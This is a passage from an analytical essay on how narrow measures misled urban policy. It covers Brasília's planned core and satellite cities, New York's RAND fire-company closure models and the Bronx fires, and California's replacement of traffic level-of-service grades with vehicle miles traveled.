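Residents undid some of the plan themselves. Costa had turned the shop windows toward the trees and pedestrian paths, with parking on the other side. In a few commercial areas, people turned the shops back to face the street. Many senior officials left the superblocks to build individual houses across the lake, often in elaborate historical styles, and joined exclusive private clubs instead of the neighborhood clubs the planners had intended. These changes show that residents can partly correct a fixed plan, though wealthier residents had much more power to do so.

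We can learn from these interviews what people missed, but not how many residents felt the same way. Holston objected to planners who try to start again from an imagined future, but he did not conclude that cities should grow without planning. He argued that these planners had to build with the society they wished to replace. Brasília's builders and officials therefore brought Brazil's inequalities with them.

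James C. Scott's account of Brasília in *Seeing Like a State* draws heavily on Holston. Scott considered Brasília the closest thing to a complete high-modernist city. He argued that its order was easy to see from the air but did little for daily life, and that it depended on an unplanned city whose workers built and served it. Holston's evidence supports this reading, although "unplanned" needs qualification because there were early proposals for satellite towns.

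Brasília also only partly fits Scott's conditions for disaster, one of which is an authoritarian state. An elected president began the project despite open opposition, and the military dictatorship that took power in 1964 consolidated it. The District's residents did not elect a governor until 1990. National elections could have stopped its construction, but they gave the people of Taguatinga little power over where they lived.

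### Better services and wider gaps

The planned city had attractions. Holston heard repeatedly that it was free of the congestion, crime and pollution of other Brazilian cities, and that "things function" there. Many people came to value this more than the street life they had lost. He also surveyed several ministries and found that senior officials whose appointments ended overwhelmingly arranged another government post and stayed, though they could often have found work elsewhere. Their choice is better evidence of satisfaction than a polite answer in an interview. But senior posts often came with a residence, a car and servants, so it is weak evidence of how satisfied people without such benefits were.

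Life in the satellite cities compared well with life in poor districts elsewhere. Holston compared figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s for Ceilândia, the poorest satellite city, with those for the poorest part of São Paulo's outskirts.

| Service | Ceilândia | São Paulo's Area VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with sewers | 60% | 19% |
| Homes with telephones | 11% | 5% |
| Homes with trash collection | 100% | 80% |
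| Streets with lighting | 74% | 25% |

A local saying held that if you had to be poor in Brazil, it was better to be poor in Brasília. The table suggests that this was often right for migrants who would otherwise have gone to the edge of São Paulo. The table does not cover how long they commuted or the families whom officials moved against their will.

The gap within the District was very large, however. In the 1980 census, the proportion of workers earning more than ten times the minimum wage was twice as high in the Federal District as in São Paulo. It was also three and a half times as high as in Sobradinho, a relatively prosperous satellite city. These ratios allow a rough estimate of the gap between the core and the satellites. Let *d* be the proportion of high earners in the whole District and *c* the proportion in the core. If a quarter of workers lived in the core and every satellite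 resembled Sobradinho, then

*d* = ¼*c* + ¾(*d* / 3.5)

This gives *c* ≈ 3.1*d*, so high earners would have been about 11 times as common in the core as in the satellites. The calculation assumes that workers were distributed as residents were, and it may understate the gap because other satellites were poorer than Sobradinho. The result agrees with Holston's finding that high incomes were concentrated overwhelmingly in the planned city and around the lake.

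This division does not show in averages for the District. In 2021 the District had the highest score of any Brazilian state or district on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. That is still an achievement, because most of its people live outside the planned core.

UNESCO made Brasília a World Heritage Site in 1987, the first city complex of the modern era on the list. Local and national authorities based their preservation rules on Costa's report. The rules protect the trees, open ground and low buildings that residents of the superblocks enjoy. They also make it harder to add homes near the main concentration of jobs, so the 1957 plan still affects how far people in the satellite cities must travel.

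### Did the capital develop the interior?

Kubitschek's larger aim was to populate and develop the center of the country. When construction began, the Central Plateau had fewer than one person per square kilometer. By 1980 it had about four, Holston reports, while Brazil's population had grown by only about 70 percent since 1960. The plateau then held about 7 million people, or about 6 percent of Brazilians. Only about a sixth of them lived in the Federal District, so most of the growth was outside the capital.

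Kubitschek would have hoped for this result, but Brasília may not have caused it. His government also built highways, and farming expanded across the region in later years. To isolate the capital's effect, a study would have to compare places that gained a connection to Brasília with similar places that did not. The roads complicate this comparison because a government could have built many of them without moving the capital.

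### Success inside the boundary

Brasília met several of its stated goals. It opened on the promised day, traffic in the planned city moved without jams for years, and the core kept its order and greenery. But the attempt to mix social classes failed even inside the core, because the richest officials left the superblocks. Novacap also failed to house the whole population within Costa's scheme.

Much of Brasília's apparent success depends on judging only the planned city, which had good services, light traffic and few poor people. Across the whole Federal District, the same decisions produced long commutes for workers and a sharp division by income. This is a form of misspecification in which success is judged over too small an area. The term fits imperfectly, because many people in the satellite towns had chosen to come and were probably better off than they would have been elsewhere. The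 plan harmed them mainly by keeping them far from the opportunities it had placed in the center.

Costa had imagined the platform at the crossing of the two axes as a refined, cosmopolitan center. When he visited one evening in the 1980s, he found it full of people from the satellite cities, drinking and talking before the journey home. He said they were right and he had been wrong, and that they had taken over a place not designed for them. He was proud of the result. The crowd gathered at the bus station there because nearly everyone who lived outside had to pass through it.

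Chandigarh, in northern India, had a similar start. Le Corbusier planned it from 1951 as a capital for Punjab, with large rectangular sectors and a separate district for government. As in Brasília, the planners provided for half a million people, and laborers built informal settlements. The 2011 census counted just over a million residents in the surrounding territory. But Le Corbusier ran a shopping street through the sectors, so his plan left more room for street commerce than Brasília's did.

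Indonesia has been building a new capital, Nusantara, on Borneo since 2022, and in 2025 its government set 2028 as the date for it to become the political capital. The government promotes it as a "smart city" that will use digital systems to manage services. Its published targets are far more exact than Costa's, and include making 80 percent of trips by public transport, on foot or by bicycle, and having no poverty among residents by 2035. The transport target corrects one of Brasília's mistakes, but the poverty target could repeat another. A city can reach zero poverty either by raising the incomes of poor residents or by making sure poor people live somewhere else.

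## New York's fire stations: closing companies by a response-time model

The jury for Brasília chose a layout without calculating how well it would work, but New York's Fire Department used formulas when it closed fire companies in the 1970s. The formulas predicted how far the remaining companies would travel to an alarm. Fires destroyed much of the South Bronx in the same decade, and several writers have blamed the formulas. The case is closer to present-day city software than urban renewal or Brasília are, because the analysts had an explicit measure, tested their formulas, and worked for a client who acted on the results.

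### Why the city hired RAND

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while firefighting resources hardly changed. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, recall that some fire companies, each a crew with its vehicle, went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour. Engine companies put water on the fire, and ladder companies force their way in and rescue people. The department's costs were growing by more than 20 percent a year, largely because of higher wages.

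Mayor John Lindsay's budget director believed that analysis could slow the growth of the city's problems. He turned to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had grown out of work for the Air Force and wanted civilian contracts. They set up the New York City–RAND Institute, whose Fire Project ran from January 1968 until September 1975. Peter Kolesar worked on the project, so in his later articles he is partly defending his own work, although he is frank about some of its limits.

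Lindsay had not consulted the agencies before hiring RAND, and some officials regarded the analysts as spies for City Hall. The fire chief saw them as allies who could advance plans he already had. The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and read the files on fatal fires. They spent months repairing five years of alarm records on punch cards that nobody had analyzed. This fieldwork weakens the comparison with high modernism, since Le Corbusier had been proud of working far from the mayor's office. But the analysts learned much less about tenants and landlords, who also affected how many fires there were, than about firefighters and dispatchers.

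### Response time as the measure

The department existed to save lives and property, so to judge a closure the analysts needed to know how much extra harm each minute of delay would cause. In 1972 or 1973 one of them, Edward Ignall, wrote a memo asking his colleagues what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing the damage in past fires with the distance the first company had traveled. He noted that this would be difficult because the records lacked response times and good measures of how far a fire had spread when the crew arrived. Some fires also burned for a long time before anyone noticed them, and some grew much faster than others.

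The memo appears in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from a 1998 book by the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who became the project's most persistent critics. They think the later mistakes followed from the choice to measure the service by response time. They would have measured it by deaths, injuries, fire damage and the number of fires that grew because crews were busy elsewhere.

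The analysts knew that response time was a proxy for saving lives and property. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using internal measures in place of such outcomes. Thomson (2012), in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes a 1975 paper in which the analysts presumed that faster responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Arthur Swersey, another member of the project, was still using travel time two decades later because no study had reliably estimated the value of arriving a minute sooner.

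Response time was a reasonable proxy for fire protection, since a crew that arrives sooner will usually find a smaller fire. But response times in the models ended when the crew reached the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace estimate that another two to ten minutes could pass before the first water reached the fire, with longer delays in crowded tenements than in single-family houses. Two neighborhoods with the same response time could therefore have very different protection.

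### The square-root law

The project's most influential formula came from a conversation between Kolesar and Edward Blum, the project's leader. Kolesar wondered aloud whether a simple law related the number of companies to the distance they traveled. Blum replied that distance must fall with the square root of the number of companies, because distance is the square root of area.

Suppose that a district of 16 square miles has four evenly spaced companies. Each covers 4 square miles, a square with sides of 2 miles. If the district had 16 companies, each would cover 1 square mile, a square with sides of 1 mile. Four times as many companies would halve the distances. Kolesar and Blum's *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973) developed the idea, which led to the formula

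*D* = *k* √(*A* / (*n* − *b*))

where *D* is the average distance that the first company travels to an alarm, *A* is the area of the district, *n* is the number of companies stationed there, *b* is the average number that are busy, and *k* is a constant that depends on the streets and on how the companies are spaced.

Real districts are not evenly spaced squares, so the analysts tested the law on a computer simulation of the Bronx. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978) explain in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* that a live test would have meant removing companies from real neighborhoods and endangering people. In a typical run for the South Bronx, the average distance was about 1.83 miles divided by the square root of the number of available companies, almost exactly as the law predicted. The table uses this result to show the effect of closing one company in a district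 of that size.

| Companies available | Increase in average distance | Extra distance per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 15 | 3% | 0.015 miles (about 80 feet) |
| From 6 to 5 | 10% | 0.07 miles (about 375 feet) |
| From 4 to 3 | 15% | 0.14 miles (about 750 feet) |

A closure therefore seems to do little harm in a district with many companies. The middle row shows the same dense district at a busy time. If 10 of its 16 companies are out on calls, only 6 can respond to the next alarm. Closing a company doesn't reduce the number of calls, so it cuts the available companies from 6 to 5, and its effect in percentage terms is three times as large as when every company is free.

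The total travel a closure adds also depends on the number of alarms. When every company is free, closing one in the district with four companies adds about nine times as much distance per alarm as closing one in the district with 16. The district with 16 would need more than nine times as many alarms before a closure there added more total travel. When ten of its companies are busy, it would need only twice as many, and a district with ten companies out at once could easily have that many. A closure there that looks better by this measure at quiet times could therefore look worse when many companies are busy.

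Using the average number of busy companies hides part of this problem. If 8 companies are available half the time and 2 the other half, the average is 5, for which the formula gives 0.82 miles. The true average distance is 0.97 miles, because distance rises steeply when few companies are left. Ignall and colleagues recognized that this made the law approximate, and they tested whether the error mattered. The curve that best fitted long-run averages for South Bronx ladder companies was somewhat steeper than a square root. On that curve, going from 6 available companies to 5 adds about 12 percent to the distance. They judged the square-root law close enough, and it probably was for estimating distance.

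The simulation was a weaker check than a test on real fires, because a formula can match a simulation closely even if both leave out the same things. Ignall and colleagues assumed that the simulation represented the Fire Department's operations adequately, and they did not examine this assumption in the paper.

### Choosing the companies to close

To choose which companies to close, the city needed a rule about what counted as fair or efficient, as well as a formula for distance. According to Wallace and Wallace, the analysts sorted neighborhoods into seven classes of hazard, from valuable commercial property to areas of one- and two-story wooden houses, and tried to even out response times within each class. An area with faster response times than the average for its class could lose a company.

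This rule was flawed because the city had put extra companies where there were extra fires. In 1968, for example, an arbitration over firefighters' workload forced it to open 16 companies in poor neighborhoods, usually to relieve an overworked company nearby. Those districts then had short response times on paper, which made them look overprotected. Thomson points out that the areas with the fastest responses also lost the most to fire. Hazard classes should have corrected for this, but the Wallaces found them too broad. One class contained East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale, which had very different housing and density.

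Some of the model's inputs were also rough. According to the Wallaces, the analysts assumed that off-peak alarms came in at 40 percent of the peak rate, and that two engines and two ladders answered each alarm, when the standard response was three engines and two ladders. The second assumption would make companies appear available more often than they were.

In 1975 the project produced a second tool, the firehouse-siting model, with money from the federal housing department. The model mapped alarm boxes and firehouses and calculated the travel time to each box before and after a proposed closure. Its response times were static, meaning they were calculated as if every company was in its firehouse and ready to go. Under that assumption, a second engine in the same firehouse does not make the first arrival any faster, because both engines start from the same place.

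The siting model's assumption that companies were always available was safe in many cities. In New Haven, Connecticut, the busiest company in 1990 went out 1,286 times and was busy for 4.5 percent of the year (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, 1993). A New York company with 8,000 runs of the same average length would have been busy for 28 percent of the year, and for much more of a summer evening. From 1975 the department chose the areas for cuts with the earlier formula, which allowed for busy companies, and then chose the company within each area with the siting model, which did not.

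The formulas could have served other goals. In 1976 Kenneth Rider, a member of the project, published a version with an adjustable setting. At one end it minimized average travel time citywide, and at the other it made travel times as equal as possible between regions. Managers could see several allocations and choose one, so they could see how each weighed average speed against equality, a value judgment that a single recommendation would have hidden. Both goals were still defined by travel time.

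### The closures and the budget

The city made its first changes in November 1972, when it disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer vehicles to alarms that were less likely to be serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) reports that the changes saved more than $5 million a year, reduced the companies' workload and distributed it more equitably. The savings were a little over 1 percent of the department's $375 million operating budget. The project cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than the cost of one fire company.

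By 1974 New York was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. The department used the models to find those that seemed likely to harm fire protection least. By 1978, by Green and Kolesar's count, it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The totals evidently differ because the two sources treat moves and reopenings differently, but both are large.

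In the earlier table of control, the models count as systems that only recommend. The mayor and the fire commissioner could reject a closure, and politics affected the list. Abraham Beame, who had openly opposed the institute when he was the city's comptroller, was mayor during most of the later cuts. Companies still closed despite his opposition to RAND, which suggests that the shortage of money would have forced closures with or without a formula.

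Politics also blocked changes that might have helped. The analysts noticed early on that the same number of companies was on duty at all hours, although fires peaked in the evening. They devised several ways to put more crews on duty when they were needed, but the firefighters' union defeated all of them. The city closed companies instead, which reduced protection at all hours, including the evening peak.

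Residents and the union sued to stop the closures and lost. Green and Kolesar write that the strong analysis behind the decisions helped the city to win. Residents had no calculation of their own to show how the closures would affect them. The city later reopened some companies, and the Wallaces report that these were mainly in racially and economically mixed areas, where residents had political influence and could enlist experts to challenge the models.

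### The critics and the modelers' reply

Wallace and Wallace obtained the project's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures for decades. Their central claim is that cuts in fire service set off an epidemic of building fires. In their account, when too few crews arrive, a fire spreads to more apartments, and the landlord then abandons the damaged building. Empty buildings are more likely to burn and to drive away the neighbors, so fires and abandonment spread from block to block.

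The Wallaces also accuse the city of intending some of this. In 1976 the housing commissioner, Roger Starr, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant concentrating service cuts in declining neighborhoods so that people would leave. The Wallaces argue that the fire closures had put the same policy into practice before Starr named it. His proposal is good evidence that a senior official welcomed the shrinking of poor districts, but weaker evidence of the motive for the 1972 closures, which came before it and followed a response-time rule.

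The journalist Joe Flood brought the story to a wider audience in *The Fires* (2010). His publisher, Penguin Random House, says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models. Estimates of the displacement vary widely. A PhillyVoice article on a later history gives a figure of 250,000 for people who lost their homes in the Bronx.

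In *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), the Wallaces questioned the modelers' competence and professional responsibility. The modelers replied in the journal *Management Science* that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and were not really criticizing the article they claimed to be discussing (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*). Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still treated the project as a high-impact success that others could learn from.

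More data could settle some of the dispute. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975), a study from the project, found in a field experiment that traffic and time of day made little difference to speed. The Wallaces object that 11 of the 15 units in the experiment were in Lower Manhattan, and that none of the 15 was an engine company. This is a fair objection to using the results for Brooklyn or the Bronx. Later tests gave the method more support. In New Haven, average travel times for 50 actual fires agreed closely with the method's predictions.

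But accurate predictions of travel time would not answer the Wallaces' main objection that the city was optimizing the wrong quantity. The modelers' better defense is that the city was going to close companies anyway. Without a model, officials might have closed the ones whose neighbors had the least power to object, often in the same poor districts. The later reopenings make this plausible. By this defense, the analysts are not to blame for the number of closures, but they are still to blame for telling the public that the losses would be small when they did not know how much difference a minute's delay would make.

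### Arson for insurance

In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues instead that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance. Temple University (2025), where Ansfield teaches, dates this wave of arson from 1968 to the early 1980s and says it struck many American cities.

The insurance came from a 1968 reform. Private insurers had been leaving poor city neighborhoods, and many left after the riots of the 1960s. Congress authorized Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, through which states made coverage available to owners whom private insurers had refused. By 1970, 26 states had them. The plans could not reject a building because of conditions in the neighborhood, even a high risk of fire. Insurers shared the losses, so each had little reason to check applicants carefully. Payouts often reflected a building's replacement cost less depreciation,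 which could far exceed its market price.

The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, a review of Ansfield's book, mentions a building on Belmont Avenue that a landlord bought for $5,000 and insured for $250,000. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* adds that he hired a local handyman to set it on fire in the summer of 1976. A faster fire engine would have hindered an owner like this only slightly, if at all.

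Cases like this show that the scheme existed, but not how common it was. The Wallaces argue that proven arson was always a small share of fires, and that campaigns against it diverted money from firefighting. But proven cases are a poor guide to the total, because arson destroys much of its own evidence. A 1978 federal report found no conclusive proof that FAIR plans had encouraged arson.

Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, tried to measure the effect of FAIR plans on housing without having to prove arson. They followed about 6,000 census tracts in 26 large cities from 1950 to 1990. Records of individual policies were scarce, so they used city directories to find the tracts where insurance offices had disappeared between 1940 and 1967. Owners in those tracts were the most likely to need a FAIR plan.

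Because insurers tended to leave neighborhoods that were already declining, the study used a triple-difference design:

Effect = (Δ*R* − Δ*S*) in FAIR states − (Δ*R* − Δ*S*) in other states

Here Δ*R* is the change in the number of pre-war homes in tracts with reduced access to insurers, and Δ*S* is the change in tracts with stable access. As an invented example, suppose that in FAIR states, tracts with reduced access lost 500 homes each and tracts with stable access lost 150, a gap of 350. If the gap in other states was 40, ordinary decline probably explains 40 of the 350, and the estimated effect of the plans is a loss of 310 homes per tract.

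The estimated loss was 313 pre-war homes per affected tract, or 29.8 percent of the average stock in 1950. About a third of the loss had occurred by 1970 and nearly 90 percent by 1980. The effect was large for rental and multi-family housing, but small and statistically insignificant for owner-occupied homes. This is what one would expect if landlords were responding to the chance of a payout.

Other checks support this finding. The two groups of tracts had followed similar trends in the 1950s. When Ellen and colleagues repeated the analysis with law offices instead of insurance offices, they found no effect, so a general departure of professional firms is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when they left out each city in turn, including New York. In a separate comparison of 43 cities, those in FAIR states had 32 percent more building fires after 1968 than the others, allowing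 for each city's earlier trend.

Only about 4 percent of the study's tracts had lost insurers in states without early plans, so the comparison group is small. The 313 homes include some that owners neglected or abandoned, which the study cannot separate from those that burned. The evidence on fires is weaker than the evidence on housing because it compares whole cities and because the states also differed in other ways.

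### How much blame belongs to the model

The closures did not start the disaster, but they could have made it worse. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, before the project had changed anything, and much of the housing loss that Ellen and colleagues measured came before the first closures in November 1972. The Wallaces themselves date the spreading pattern of fires to 1968.

RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) partly answered Ignall's question, using records of 115,000 structural fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. It defined a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of a building's contents. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were serious when the crew arrived typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile of travel. If that is a proportional increase, the extra 0.07 miles from the busy-night example would make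 serious fires only about 0.35 percent more common. Even if it means five more serious fires per hundred fires for each extra mile, the closure would add only about one serious fire for every 300 fires.

These figures make it hard to blame longer trips by the first crew for the destruction of whole neighborhoods. They are not conclusive, because the data come from before the closures and describe each fire only as it was when firefighters arrived. They leave out the harm done when the second crew is late, when dispatchers send one engine instead of three, or when firefighters are exhausted. In 1975 the city also cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. If the Wallaces are right that one badly controlled fire led to others, small delays could have done more damage in total than the RAND figures suggest.

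Nobody can calculate the model's share of the damage from this evidence. The housing study did not measure fire protection, and in New York the neighborhoods that lost insurers overlapped with those that lost fire companies. To isolate the effect of the closures, a study would have to compare blocks near a closed company with similar blocks that kept their company and whose landlords had the same access to insurance. It would also have to separate the companies that the model selected from those that officials would have cut anyway.

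The evidence does support the narrower charge that the models helped direct cuts toward districts that had many companies because they had many fires, and made those cuts easier to defend in court. Some fires probably did more damage as a result. Insurance that made a burned building worth more than a standing one has better statistical support as a major cause of the housing loss, and it operated in cities that never closed a company on RAND's advice. It was a policy with a good purpose but a badly designed payout, and creating it did not require a computer model.

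### Later uses of the siting model

New Haven used the siting model in 1991 and got a better result, partly because the fire chief disagreed with its first recommendation. The analysts had found that closing Engine 9 would save the city about $750,000 a year and raise average citywide travel time by less than five seconds. Swersey and colleagues warned that this average was misleading, since travel would take about 45 seconds longer in the area that lost the company. They expected a delay of that length at about two serious fires a year.

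The chief proposed cutting an emergency medical unit instead. When the analysts examined that idea, they realized they had defined the problem too narrowly. Since 1983, medical calls had risen from about 10,000 a year to 16,000, while building fires had fallen by about half. Both kinds of crew spent most of their time waiting. The city adopted a plan in which crews trained in both firefighting and emergency medicine answered both kinds of call. The plan saved nearly 10 percent of the firefighting budget and sped up medical responses considerably, but it slightly weakened fire protection.

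Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration used New York's own version of the model to support closing six firehouses in 2003. The commissioner told the City Council that three months of data had confirmed the model's predictions. But when Green and Kolesar interviewed the staff who ran it, they found that the program could no longer weight response times by how often fires occurred, as it had in the 1970s. Nobody understood the old code well enough to restore the feature, so the staff adjusted the results by hand.

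In 2011 the department listed 20 more companies for closure. Thomson mapped these and the six from 2003 and found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. The department reported an average response time of 4 minutes and 3 seconds for structural fires, but firefighters took more than four minutes to reach about 46 percent of serious fires between late 2002 and 2010.

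The department is now working with Columbia University on new tools for dispatching ambulances and fire crews. The university's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* describes simulations that will let officials test a policy before trying it on the streets, and a five-year research project that began in 2025.

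## Traffic level of service: a measure California replaced

Level of service is a grade from A to F for how freely cars move on a road or through a junction. For decades California's cities used it to judge whether a new development would harm the environment. Like the response times in New York's fire models, it measured something real, since drivers lose time to delays. But using it discouraged building homes in the places where people drive least, and in 2013 the state passed a law to replace it.

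### How a junction gets its grade

The grades first appeared in the 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual*, an engineering handbook, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*. The Green Book, the standard guide to road design, recommends a target grade for each type of road, and many states and cities set their own targets. Federal rules don't require a minimum grade, but some local engineers believed they did, and in 2016 the Federal Highway Administration issued a memo to correct them.

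At a traffic signal, the grade depends on control delay, the time a driver loses because of the signal. The Town of Babylon's *Appendix C Level of Service Definitions* divides this delay into time spent slowing down, moving up in the queue, standing still and speeding up again. Engineers average the delay over all vehicles, usually in the busiest hour. The Texas Department of Transportation's *10.3.4.4 Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)* gives the current thresholds.

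| Grade | Average delay per vehicle |
|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds or less |
| B | Over 10, up to 20 seconds |
| C | Over 20, up to 35 seconds |
| D | Over 35, up to 55 seconds |
| E | Over 55, up to 80 seconds |
| F | Over 80 seconds |

The average delay is per vehicle, so a bus with 50 passengers counts the same as a car with one, and pedestrians don't count. The cutoffs between grades are conventions. The 1994 manual graded signals by the time vehicles spent stopped, and gave an F at 60 seconds.

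For a single lane, the usual formula adds two kinds of delay. As the University of Idaho explains, the first is the wait if cars arrived evenly, and the second covers random bunching and queues that one green light fails to clear. For a signal with fixed timing, over 15 minutes, it is

*d* = *r*² / (2*L*(1 − *v*/*s*)) + 225[(*x* − 1) + √((*x* − 1)² + 16*x*/*c*)]

where *d* is the average delay in seconds, *L* is the length of the signal's cycle, *r* is the length of the red light, *v* is the number of cars arriving per hour, *s* is the hourly rate at which a queue moves off on green, *c* is the lane's hourly capacity, and *x* is *v*/*c*. The second term is small in a quiet lane but rises steeply as the lane fills.

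### Two hundred homes in two places

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study the environmental harm a project may do and reduce it where feasible. A 1990 state law tied level-of-service grades for traffic to these studies. By the late 1990s, the state's sample checklist asked whether a project would exceed a level-of-service standard, according to the Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Preliminary Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Transportation Analysis* (2013). An analyst would estimate how many car trips the project would create, predict the drivers' routes, add those cars to existing traffic and simulate the affected junctions.

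Suppose a developer could build 200 homes either downtown or at the urban edge, and the city treats any grade below D as a significant harm. The signal nearest each site has a 90-second cycle with 50 seconds of red, and controls a lane that can handle 800 cars an hour. The downtown lane is already nearly full.

The daily driving figure for the edge homes follows a sample calculation in *Updating Transportation Impacts Analysis in the CEQA Guidelines* (Governor's Office of Planning and Research, 2014), with 9.52 car trips per home and 10 miles per trip. The downtown figure assumes 5 trips per home of 5 miles each, because residents can walk or take a bus to more places.

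| | Downtown | Urban edge |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per hour before the project | 760 | 300 |
| Cars added | 40 | 80 |
| Average delay before | 45.8 seconds | 18.0 seconds |
| Average delay after | 56.8 seconds | 19.6 seconds |
| Grade | Falls from D to E | Stays at B |
| Residents' daily driving | 5,000 miles | 19,040 miles |

The downtown project fails and the edge project passes, although the edge residents drive almost four times as far. The downtown project does add more delay at its own junction, about three hours in total across all drivers during the busiest hour, compared with about half an hour at the edge. But the edge residents' cars go on to other signals. If the 80 cars later spread out over eight nearly full lanes like the downtown one, ten in each, they would add about 2.4 seconds to the average delay in each lane. Every lane would keep its D grade, yet the total extra delay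 would be about five hours. The study is misspecified partly because its scope is narrow, so it detects a large change at one junction but misses small changes at many.

A failing grade also led to poor remedies. The developer could shrink the project, which often moved some of the homes to places where people drive more. Or the developer could pay to widen the junction, which lengthened the crossing for pedestrians and could take space from bicycles or buses. A bus lane could count as a harm if it delayed cars.

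### Why wider roads fill up

Widening roads also tends to create more traffic, an effect called induced demand. When a bigger road makes driving faster, some people choose more distant destinations, switch from transit to cars, or make trips they would have skipped. Over several years, developers also build farther out along the road, and the new residents make long trips.

Researchers express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage increase in vehicle miles traveled (VMT) for each 1 percent increase in lane miles. VMT is the total distance that all vehicles cover. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research's *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018) reports that long-run estimates mostly range from 0.6 to slightly above 1.0. Short-run estimates are lower because they leave out changes in where people build.

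The advisory's highest estimate, 1.03, comes from a 2011 study of American metropolitan areas by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner. Simply comparing areas could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore used instrumental variables, as Collins and Shester did for urban renewal. They predicted each area's highways from a 1947 interstate plan, railroad routes of 1898 and the paths of early explorers. The method relies on the plausible but unprovable assumption that, after allowing for features such as an area's past population, these old routes affect driving today only through the roads that followed them.

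The advisory turns the elasticity into a forecast:

Extra VMT = percentage increase in lane miles × existing VMT × elasticity

In a region where people drive 20 million miles a day, 1 percent more lane miles would add 120,000 miles of driving a day at an elasticity of 0.6, and 200,000 at 1.0. At 1.0, traffic per lane returns to its old level, so the relief from congestion is gone. The new road may still be worth something, since people value the extra trips. The formula doesn't suit uncongested rural roads or a new bridge that shortens many existing trips.

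### Replacing delay with distance

Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 743 on September 27, 2013. The law required a replacement for level of service that would promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, transportation networks for more than cars, and a mix of land uses. Once the new rules took effect, delay to drivers would generally no longer count as environmental harm. The state's planning office argued that delay inconveniences motorists but does not physically damage the environment.

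The office considered several replacements. The number of car trips was easiest to estimate, but it didn't account for their length. Fuel use would lose its meaning as cars became electric. Measuring hours of driving could justify wider roads, because widening saves time before it induces more traffic. Separate grades for drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and transit riders would still cover only the streets near a project. The office chose vehicle miles traveled (VMT), which reflects both the number and length of trips.

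The state published a first draft in August 2014 and a second in January 2016. It adopted the rules in December 2018, and they became mandatory on July 1, 2020. By then officials had held more than 250 meetings with interested groups, according to *CEQA* (Governor's Office of Planning and Research, 2020).

For housing, the agency reviewing a project estimates the daily miles its residents will drive and divides by the number of residents. The advisory recommends treating the impact as potentially significant if

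VMT per resident > 0.85 × the existing regional or city average

The 15 percent reduction is close to the state Air Resources Board's estimate that total driving per person would have to fall by about 14.3 percent to meet California's climate goals. In the example, the edge homes produce 35.4 miles per resident a day if each has 2.69 people, the figure in the state's sample. The downtown homes produce 12.5 miles per resident if each has two people. If the regional average is 25 miles, the limit is 15 percent lower, or 21.25, so the downtown project now passes and the edge project fails.

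Agencies can skip the calculation for many projects. They may generally presume that the impact is small if a project generates fewer than 110 trips a day, stands within half a mile of a major transit stop, or consists entirely of affordable housing in a built-up area. The advisory tells agencies to count driving that continues past a city boundary. It also warns that a project near transit may increase driving if it replaces affordable homes with fewer, more expensive ones. It says the analysis should include the extra driving of the people the project displaces, whereas urban renewal agencies' accounts had no comparable entry for displaced tenants.

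Agencies that expand roads may still choose their own measure. Caltrans, the state transportation department, chose VMT for its highway projects although the law did not require it to, according to Planetizen's *SB 743*.

### Costs, forecasts and rural projects

The law firm Holland & Knight (2014) objected to the first draft because it added a mandatory study and recommended remedies that the firm thought would conflict with the goal of building in existing urban areas. Elkind, answering a different critic, wrote that the vehicle miles traveled (VMT) study would replace the old traffic study, and that projects near transit would usually need neither. He also pointed out that the state was measuring miles per person, so a large building would not fail just because it housed many people.

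In *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?*, Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin (2024) surveyed planning directors in 94 California cities and counties and found that 83 percent of these places still required level-of-service analysis under their own rules, outside CEQA. Twenty-six percent of the directors said that using both measures cost much more than level of service alone had, 40 percent said slightly more, 18 percent about the same and 16 percent less. Holland & Knight was therefore right about costs in many places, but costs rose partly because cities and counties kept the measure the state had dropped.

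Forty-two percent of the directors expected fewer projects to have significant transportation impacts under VMT, and 43 percent expected more. Costs tended to be lower in denser places, as the law intended.

These answers don't establish whether developers built more homes downtown or people drove less, and there is little direct evidence on either. A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because the rules became mandatory during the pandemic, when commuting changed for other reasons. In *Senate Bill No. 768* (2024), the legislature ordered the state housing department to study the use of VMT under CEQA.

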